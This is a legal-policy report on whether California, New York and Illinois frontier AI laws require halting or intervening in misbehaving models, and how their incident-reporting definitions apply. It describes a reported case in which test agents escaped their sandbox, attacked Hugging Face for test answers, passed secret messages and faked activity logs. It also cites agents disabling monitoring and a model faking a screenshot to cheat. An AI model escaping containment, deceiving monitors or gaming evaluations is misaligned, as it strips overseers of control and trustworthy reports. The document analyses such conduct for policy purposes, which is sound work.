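# Whether US frontier AI transparency laws require anyone to intervene in or halt a model

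## The state laws, and four legal meanings of halting a model

Frontier AI transparency laws are state statutes that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage extreme risks and to report serious incidents to a public office. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model at the leading edge of the field, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic build. California passed the first of these laws in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. The laws mostly require documents, namely safety plans, model reports and incident notices. It is less clear whether they also require anyone to intervene when a model misbehaves, or to switch it off, partly because "halting a model" can have several legal meanings.

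Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, and for now the state acts stand. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) presented California's act as filling the gap left by federal inaction. Since then the federal government has mainly tried to remove state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists these efforts as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, now wants stricter state laws to survive and was still reworking the text at the start of December 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November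 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Who the acts cover, and from when

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that copies much of California's wording, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois was the third state to enact such a law, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework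 and audit duties do not begin until a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three acts use the same thresholds. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can push a model over the threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, so developers are covered before they release or even finish it. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

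Few companies are that big. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among those that must register in New York by 1 January 2027. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) points out that a company cannot avoid it simply by keeping its headquarters elsewhere.

The duties mainly concern "catastrophic risk", which all three acts define as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's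 control.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except as shown below |
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Write, publish, comply with and review yearly | Same | Same, from 1 January 2028 |
| Transparency report (all frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries) | By the time of deploying a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
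| Critical safety incident report (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days, to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Independent audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |

The central document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes, among other things, how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the danger, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The transparency report is shorter and covers a single model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role in them. In all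 three states, the incident deadlines in the table shorten to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The acts set civil penalties for breaching these duties only against large developers. California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois cap it at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also produce the basic transparency report and the incident report, but no act sets a civil penalty if they fail to do so.

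### Four things that halting can mean

A statute might require a developer to have a shutdown capability, meaning the technical and organisational means to stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require companies to maintain a technical capability to shut down their AI systems. Like a fire code that requires extinguishers, such a duty requires preparation but leaves open who must use the capability and when.

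A duty to halt requires the developer to stop training, running or offering a model when a stated condition holds, even if no official asks. Its strength depends largely on the condition and on who judges whether it has been met. An outsider could check a condition such as "when the model operates outside its assigned environment", while "when the developer determines that the risk is unacceptable" leaves most of the decision to the company.

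A bar on deployment forbids the release of a model whose risk is too high. New York's original act contained one, but the March amendment removed it (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, another pending federal bill in Crowell & Moring's survey, would forbid the release of any system that meets the bill's definition of superintelligence.

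Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the regulator's costs paid. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has nearly the same clause. Both clauses are wider than a bar on deployment because they also cover developing and operating a model, but they apply only when a company has not filed or paid, regardless of how dangerous its model is. A company with a lapsed filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

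Finally, a stop order is a binding command from a court or official to stop training, running or offering a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model after finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents. The bill sensibly keeps this power separate from its capability requirement, since either could exist without the other. Congress has enacted neither bill.

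A hypothetical case shows how much the four meanings can differ. Suppose a company sells access to one model and has trained a stronger successor that it has not released. Its engineers run several hundred agents (copies of the successor that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) inside a sealed test environment. The agents find a gap in the network filter, reach the internet and set themselves up on a rented server, where they keep working. An engineer notices the traffic at two in the morning.

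If the only law in force requires a shutdown capability, the company complies by having a tested switch that the engineer can use to cut the agents' computing power and cancel their passwords. The law doesn't require anyone to use the switch, so managers may leave the agents running until morning to see what they do next.

If the law instead contained only a duty to halt, triggered by an escape from the test environment, the managers would have to stop the agents at once, whatever they might learn by waiting. But nobody would have had to build a switch beforehand. If the company had no way to reach the rented server, it would be in breach and the state could seek a penalty afterwards, but the agents would still be running.

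If the law only bars deployment, the company has broken no rule, because it has not released the successor. The escape may well show that the successor is too risky to sell next month. The bar would then apply to that release, but in the meantime the law does not apply to the agents.

If a law only gives officials the power to issue stop orders, the company can act as it likes until it receives one. Before issuing an order, an official has to know what happened and be satisfied that the legal test is met. Without a duty to report, the official may first hear of the escape from a newspaper, and even with a 15-day reporting period, the report may arrive when the agents have been on the server for two weeks. An order also stops the agents only if the company is able to carry it out.

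Any sensible drafter would combine several of these, since each one alone leaves an obvious gap. But if an existing statute contains one of the four, that isn't evidence that it contains another.

### Training, internal use and release

"Stopping a model" could also refer to either its training or its operation. Stopping a training run ends the computation that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a stopped run can usually resume later, and any saved copy can still operate. In the invented case, an order to stop training the successor would not affect the escaped agents, because they run on weights that already exist.

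Stopping internal use means shutting down the copies the company runs for its own testing, software writing or research. That would stop the agents, if the company can reach them. Customers would notice nothing because they use the older model.

Halting a model can also mean withdrawing it after release. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can cut off access. If the company has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. Critics raised this sort of problem against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. They called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

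Proposals differ in which of these they cover. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would cover development, deployment and internal use. Lau and colleagues mention a roadmap from the business group Leadership Now Project that calls for government authority to halt deployment, which would cover much less if "deployment" has its ordinary statutory meaning.

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act. Access that a third party receives primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count. New York uses the same definition, and Illinois adds access for research to the exception. A company therefore does not deploy an unreleased model by giving an outside firm access to test it, or by running copies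 on its own projects, even ten thousand of them.

The rest of the act supports this reading. The act requires the framework to cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", a phrase that would be redundant if internal use were a form of deployment. The definition of catastrophic risk also lists development, storage, use and deployment as separate activities.

Some duties still apply to internal use. The framework must address catastrophic risks that arise from it, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of those risks. In New York and Illinois, the regulator must agree to the alternative schedule. But developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, so the company in the invented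 case could run the successor model internally for a year without publishing one.

The definition would matter just as much in any future ban on deployment. A ban that used it would keep a dangerous model from customers but let the company run the model in-house at any scale. It is less clear whether the ban would also force the company to withdraw a model already on sale. "To make available" could refer to the initial release or to the whole time the model is on offer. The three acts do little to resolve this, because their transparency duties apply to new or substantially modified models.

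### Command and oversight

Whether these laws require anyone to intervene in or halt a model depends first on whether any provision, read with its definitions, creates one of four things: a duty to have a shutdown capability, a duty to halt, a risk-based bar on deployment, or a power to issue stop orders. If one does, it also matters whether the provision covers training, internal use, released models or all of them. A requirement to intervene or halt may also come from outside the three acts, through the promises a company makes in its own framework or the general powers of courts and officials.

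The other part of the question is whether what the laws require amounts to operator oversight, meaning supervision of a running system by the people who run it, with the knowledge, authority and means to intervene. Oversight can exist without a duty to halt, and vice versa. A company might watch every run closely under a law that never requires it to stop one, while another might obey a strict duty to halt even though nobody looks at the system until an alarm goes off. SB 53 uses the word "oversight" in its definition of catastrophic risk and in its list of what a framework must cover, but doesn't define the term.

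## Loss of control as an event to be reported

SB 53 uses the word "control", like "oversight", at important points without defining it. The act treats a model's escape from control as a kind of risk that companies must plan for and write about, and as a factor in whether a company must send the state a report. Neither use requires anyone to bring the model back under control.

### Where SB 53 mentions control

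In AGORA's copy of the act, the Legislature's findings list loss of control, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks as possible sources of catastrophe. Findings explain why a legislature acted but impose no obligations. The act's main chapter refers to control or oversight of a model in five places.

| Wording | Where it appears | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Definition of catastrophic risk | Large developers must address the risk in their frameworks and risk summaries |
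| A cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Definition of catastrophic risk | Same |
| A model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" | Required contents of the framework | Large developers must describe how they assess and manage this risk in internal use |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Definition of critical safety incident | Developers must report the event |
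| Deception of the developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Definition of critical safety incident | Same, if further conditions hold |

Under the act, a model's evasion of control is a catastrophic risk only if it threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that copies itself to an outside server and then sits idle has evaded its developer's control, but whether it poses a catastrophic risk depends on what it could plausibly do from there.

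The phrase "no meaningful human oversight" is part of the description of a dangerous event and does not require people to supervise their models. A company does not breach this clause by leaving its agents unattended overnight, but the lack of supervision means that a large cyberattack by those agents would be of a kind the definition covers.

When a risk meets the definition, large developers must address it in their frameworks and summaries, and no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about it. These duties mostly concern documents, but the duty to comply with the framework could require a company to act if it has promised to.

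The reporting duty depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration (copying out) of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's deception of its own developer, under certain conditions.

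A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, a much lower threshold than 50 deaths, but property damage doesn't count. Suppose an escaped model destroys several banks' records, causing $900 million in losses but no injuries. The losses are below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk has materialised on the most natural reading of those words, and the loss of control isn't reportable because nobody was hurt. The company would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived it.

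Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed. It requires a report only if the model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, so tricking a customer is not enough. The episode must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and point to a material increase in catastrophic risk.

New York copied both definitions in its March amendment, which became law as Senate bill S8828, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The matching Assembly bill, A9449, has the same categories of incident and the same conditions for deception (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The two states' findings differ slightly. California's legislators wrote that incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively", whereas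 New York's kept only the monitoring and left out the reference to loss of control. Findings create no duties in either state, so the difference has little legal effect, but it gives little reason to think that New York expected its new office to step in during an incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

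### What a developer must report, and when

In California, a frontier developer must report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The act doesn't define discovery. The 15 days could begin when the company notices the event, or only when it learns the facts that make the event a critical safety incident. These dates may be weeks apart, since engineers can see odd network traffic long before they can tell that a model was deceiving its monitors. The wording slightly favours the later date. If the later date applies, a company that investigates slowly gets longer to report, because the act sets no deadline for working out what happened.

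New York's drafters dealt with this problem by starting the 72-hour period either from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred or from the time the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A company therefore can't postpone its report by putting off a formal conclusion. The text has no rule for choosing between the two starting points, which it joins with "or", but the earlier one should govern, since otherwise the reasonable belief test would have no effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises companies that the 72-hour window "differs significantly" from California's.

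The 24-hour duty to warn an authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury applies only to a critical safety incident, so the event must already fit one of the four categories. If a model had escaped into a hospital's network and could switch off the ventilators within the hour, but nobody had been hurt yet, there would be no loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". Unless the deception category applied, the developer would have no duty under these acts to warn anyone at that point, even though a warning would be most useful then.

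A court might interpret the words broadly, because SB 53 calls for a liberal construction that serves its purposes. The legislature wanted a 24-hour warning of imminent deaths, so it presumably did not want companies to wait for the first death. But a company's lawyers would know that the text is against this reading.

The report can be as short as a paragraph. California and New York require their reporting systems to cover the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The list does not include whether the model is still running, or whether the company has tried to stop it or is able to. Arnold and Llerena give a much longer list of what officials would want to know after an incident,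 including how the company detected it, how long it took to regain control and whether any harm is continuing. A conscientious company could include all this in its statement.

### What Cal OES can do with a report

California's emergency services office, Cal OES, runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

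Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, using only anonymised and aggregated information. So few companies are large enough to train these models that even this summary may need careful editing to avoid identifying one of them.

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand more information from a company, question its staff, inspect its systems, or order it to contain, pause or shut down a model. Cal OES cannot impose penalties either, because only the Attorney General can sue for them. An official could call the company to ask what was happening, and the company would probably answer, but the act would not require it to. The most useful thing Cal OES can do during an incident is forward the report to someone who has stronger powers under another law.

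A California State Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis of the bill described the reporting mechanism as a way to ensure that officials track severe events and address them "in a timely manner". The act provides for the tracking but specifies no way to address an event beyond passing on the report.

Cal OES can't lower the reporting threshold either. The act lets it make rules that accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of California's, but not rules that change the definition of an incident. The Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to "critical safety incident". Only new legislation can change the list of reportable events. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that SB 53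 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is a fair description of the provisions on who must comply but not of that list.

New York's office will have more discretion than Cal OES, because it can adopt rules to implement the act and may consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could probably use this power to ask what a company did with the model. It is less certain that the office could also require reports of escapes that injure nobody, because a rule cannot change a statutory definition, but it might present such a requirement as an additional report. The office may also share companies' summaries of internal-use risks with other government bodies. California's act expressly permits sharing incident reports but has no such clause for those summaries. Even so, the New York office will have no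 more power than Cal OES to order a halt.

An employee might also tell officials about an escape. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies even if the danger has not yet injured anyone. The state could therefore learn of an escape that the company has no duty to report, but this depends on an employee being willing to come forward, and the model can keep running in the meantime.

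### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a test environment meant to have no access to the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models.

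Around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. California alleged in its later lawsuit against OpenAI that the attack lasted about two and a half days, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, according to its technical report of August 2026, and it told the public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

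Few people would hesitate to call this a loss of control. It is much harder to fit into the statutory categories.

The category for model weights requires death or bodily injury. The agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, and the state alleges that they also gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Nobody was physically hurt, so the event would not qualify under it even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights in either place.

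The attack closely resembles the events covered by the category for a materialised catastrophic risk, since it was a cyberattack carried out, apparently without meaningful human supervision, by agents that had evaded their developer's control. But it was too small to qualify. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and nothing suggests that it came near $1 billion. The category for loss of control does not apply either, because it also requires an injury.

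The remaining question is deception, and the evidence on it has changed since July. When Arnold and Llerena wrote that month, they thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but no public account showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 26 August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published reports on the incident (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's investigators found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

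The faked logs matter more than the escape for this purpose, because the act requires that the model used deception to subvert controls or monitoring. Exploiting a software flaw to escape is not obviously deceptive, but falsifying a log that the developer relies on to see what an agent has done comes much closer.

The category does not require malice, but it does require that the deception serve to subvert controls or monitoring. Whether an AI system's deception has that purpose is a hard question. The agents may have had no wish to deceive and may simply have been pursuing a high score by any available means. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review and concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But if a false log entry hides forbidden activity from the people monitoring it, most courts would probably infer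 the purpose from the effect.

The exclusion for evaluations is more disputed. According to KQED, the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their argument is stronger. The act excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks, not to find out whether the agents would falsify logs or attack an uninvolved company.

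The exclusion makes sense when confined to this narrower class. Developers tempt models to deceive them in order to study the behaviour, and filing an incident report each time a test worked would be pointless. The boundary may still be unclear. In a test that KQED describes, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from an isolated system and send back a message. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. If it had deceived its developer in the process, the exclusion would presumably cover deception during the requested escape, but it is less clear that it would cover deception during the extra step.

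Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to satisfy. They accept that autonomous hacking ability makes the possible consequences of agents' actions more serious, but they note that most improvements in AI models have a similar effect. An attack with limited financial damage and no injuries also seems to them far less severe than the mass harm in the definition.

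One can also reasonably argue that the incident meets the act's test, which is whether it demonstrates increased risk. A harmless event can do that, much as a near miss between two aircraft can reveal a fault in air traffic control. Hundreds of agents worked together against an outside company while falsifying the records their developer used to monitor them. This seems fairly good evidence that a larger attack of the same kind has become more likely, or at least that it was more likely than people had thought. But the act has no baseline for "increased". The comparison could be with an earlier model, the company's previous risk assessment, or the same model if it had behaved honestly, and the answer may depend on which of these one picks.

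On the evidence now public, OpenAI could have defended not reporting the attack, but a cautious company would have reported it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told a State Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings about the faked logs, which are the strongest public evidence of deception.

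#### The deadlines applied to the attack

If the attack qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report it to Cal OES. If New York's act had been in force, the report there would have been due on 23 July. An imminent risk of death or serious physical injury would have brought the deadline forward to 21 July, although the public accounts don't indicate such a risk.

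One could argue for an earlier start. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Mission Local reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. Under California's wording, a company that sees a warning sign without understanding it has probably not discovered an incident. New York's test would be stricter, because it would depend on whether the company already had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. But these earlier breakouts were separate events, and each would have to meet the conditions for a critical safety incident on its own.

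The reporting period could also have begun later. If the faked logs are what make the attack reportable, OpenAI arguably discovered the critical safety incident only when it learned of them. It knew of them by 26 August, which would make the deadline 10 September in California and 29 August in New York. Reporting deadlines for the same event could therefore be more than a month apart, depending on which fact a lawyer treats as decisive.

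None of these dates would have affected what OpenAI had to do with the agents. Between 20 July and 4 August, the reporting rules would have required it to prepare and submit four items of information, but it could have kept every agent running throughout without breaching them. OpenAI did move to contain the agents after identifying them, according to its technical report, but the reporting rules did not require it to. A company that shut its agents down within a minute would still be in breach if it filed on the sixteenth day.

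The other parties had no duty under these provisions to stop the agents either. Hugging Face could have reported the attack through the public portal, but it did not have to, and Cal OES would not have had to read the report. Cal OES would have had to review a report from OpenAI, but it could then have done little more than send it to another body.

The deadlines are also too long for this kind of event. If the attack lasted about 60 hours, a company that discovered it in the first minute could have met New York's 72-hour deadline and still reported the attack after it was over. In California, the report could have arrived nearly two weeks after the attack ended.

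The public doesn't know whether OpenAI filed a report with Cal OES anyway. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not say whether Cal OES was among them. Snow's testimony doesn't settle the matter, because he could have said the same thing whether he had received a report or had only read about the event in the news. Incident reports are exempt from disclosure, so an outsider can't simply request a copy. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, notes that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily.

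### Is the threshold too high?

Arnold and Llerena think it plainly is. Their main complaint is that a law that waits for deaths or enormous damage will mostly tell the government what it already knows. This is slightly overstated, because officials might know about a disastrous power failure without knowing that an AI model had caused it. But the same delay also affects lesser events. Without a report, the government can't see an escape that hurts nobody, and knowing about one could help it prepare for a worse one.

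They also find the deception category circular. To decide whether an incident qualifies, somebody has to establish whether the model deceived its developer and whether this reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. Those are questions for an investigation, but one purpose of a report is to tell officials that there is something to investigate. The company makes this judgement first and usually alone, although it has the most to lose from a report.

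Other fields treat near misses as worth reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and defines incidents to include both events that caused harm and those that "could have caused harm". Its framework has seven design choices, including how far a risk must have materialised before anyone has to report it. SB 53 sets this threshold high for three of its four incident categories.

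Events since July have given the critics more material. The state's complaint cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI, by its own admission to the Attorney General, lost control of agents it was testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

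A more recent episode looks closer to what the deception category was written for. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened during ordinary internal work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The company would still have had to decide whether the agents' methods were deceptive and whether they demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

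The argument for the threshold is that it keeps reports few and serious. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The argument has some merit. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest evaluation tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such case counted as deception or loss of control, developers would file reports constantly, and Cal OES, having to review them all, could easily miss a serious one.

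A broad duty might also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena raise this concern about risk assessments, arguing that a company has a reason to assess less if it must report only what its assessments find and no law sets a minimum standard for them. The same could be true of monitoring, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more escapes to report than one that does not.

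These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they don't show that it should be injury or mass damage. A legislature could require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's computer system without permission. This rule would exclude the fake screenshot and include the attack on Hugging Face, and it would not require anyone to decide what the model intended. The number of reports would probably be manageable too. Even if all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had met this test in a single year, OpenAI would have filed fewer than two short reports a week.

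To limit the burden of reporting, Arnold and Llerena would match the threshold for reporting to how much a report must contain. A law that requires only a date and a few sentences, they argue, can cover a wide range of events, with narrow categories reserved for more demanding disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement SB 53, are more sympathetic to the act, which they see as a first step towards gathering evidence for later policy. They too conclude that California will need to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. But they also include the sorting of incident reports among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages these risks, so they do not see more reports as an end in itself.

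OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law by requiring monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would go further than lowering the reporting threshold, because a company can report only what it has noticed, and Hugging Face noticed this attack before OpenAI did.

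## The duty to follow one's own published framework

SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to stop a model, but it does require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a company's framework says it will stop a model under certain conditions, the law seems to require it to do so when those conditions arise. This is the best argument that SB 53 imposes a duty to halt. The argument is sound, but it makes only existing promises binding, so the duty depends on what each company has promised and in which document.

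### From a promise to a duty

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. In AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
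3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. securing the weights of unreleased models;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
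9. ensuring through internal governance that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that circumvent oversight.

A plan to stop a model would fit under several of these headings. A pre-release review could end with the developer deciding not to release the model, and an incident response could include shutting down the agents that caused the incident.

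The act also penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". This is a separate violation from failing to publish one, so a developer that publishes a framework and then doesn't follow it has still broken the law.

If the invented company whose agents escaped to a rented server at two in the morning had a framework that said, "We will immediately shut down every copy of a model that leaves its test environment," managers who left the agents running until daylight would have violated SB 53. This would be a duty to halt, and it would apply to an unreleased model in internal use without an order from any official.

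A company that sincerely misreads its own framework has still failed to comply with it, although the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is. The act has an exception for false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but it applies only to the rules on statements.

The same argument will work in New York and Illinois once their compliance duties take effect. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, that the California and New York laws add legal weight to voluntary frameworks but let the companies decide what goes in them.

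### How little a framework can contain

The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters but does not specify what the approach must be. A company can cover the fourth item by describing a review process, even if the review can never end in a refusal. It could also write that it responds to incidents by investigating them and deciding case by case what to do. If its agents then escaped, it could investigate, decide to leave them running, and still comply with its framework.

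The act sets a minimum standard for frameworks, though a low one. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. A statement of good intentions arguably contains no protocols, and the penalty clause also covers a failure to publish "a compliant document". Because the act says it should be construed liberally, a court might reject a framework that described no way of containing a model. The court would have much more trouble finding that every framework must name a point at which the company stops, because the Legislature let developers choose both the thresholds and the mitigations.

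The Legislature chose SB 53's limited approach knowingly. The California State Assembly committee's analysis called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of the bill's predecessor. Ziosi and colleagues describe the act as relying on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design appropriate practices and disclose the evidence behind them. They list how detailed frameworks should be among the design choices California faces as it begins to implement the act.

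A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The redacted material could conceivably include a precise trigger for shutting down a model.

Gallagher reports that policy analyst Dean Ball considers it a strength of SB 53 that it prescribes so little, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best standards. She accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but objects to letting companies write the ones that bind them. Her model is American accounting, where an expert non-profit body sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision, and no one expects a public company to write the rules for its own audit.

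Ball's point is good against a statute that names particular tests or safeguards, which could be out of date within a year. It is weaker against a rule requiring each framework to include some condition for stopping a model and to specify who decides whether that condition has been met. The company would still choose the condition and could revise it as the technology changed.

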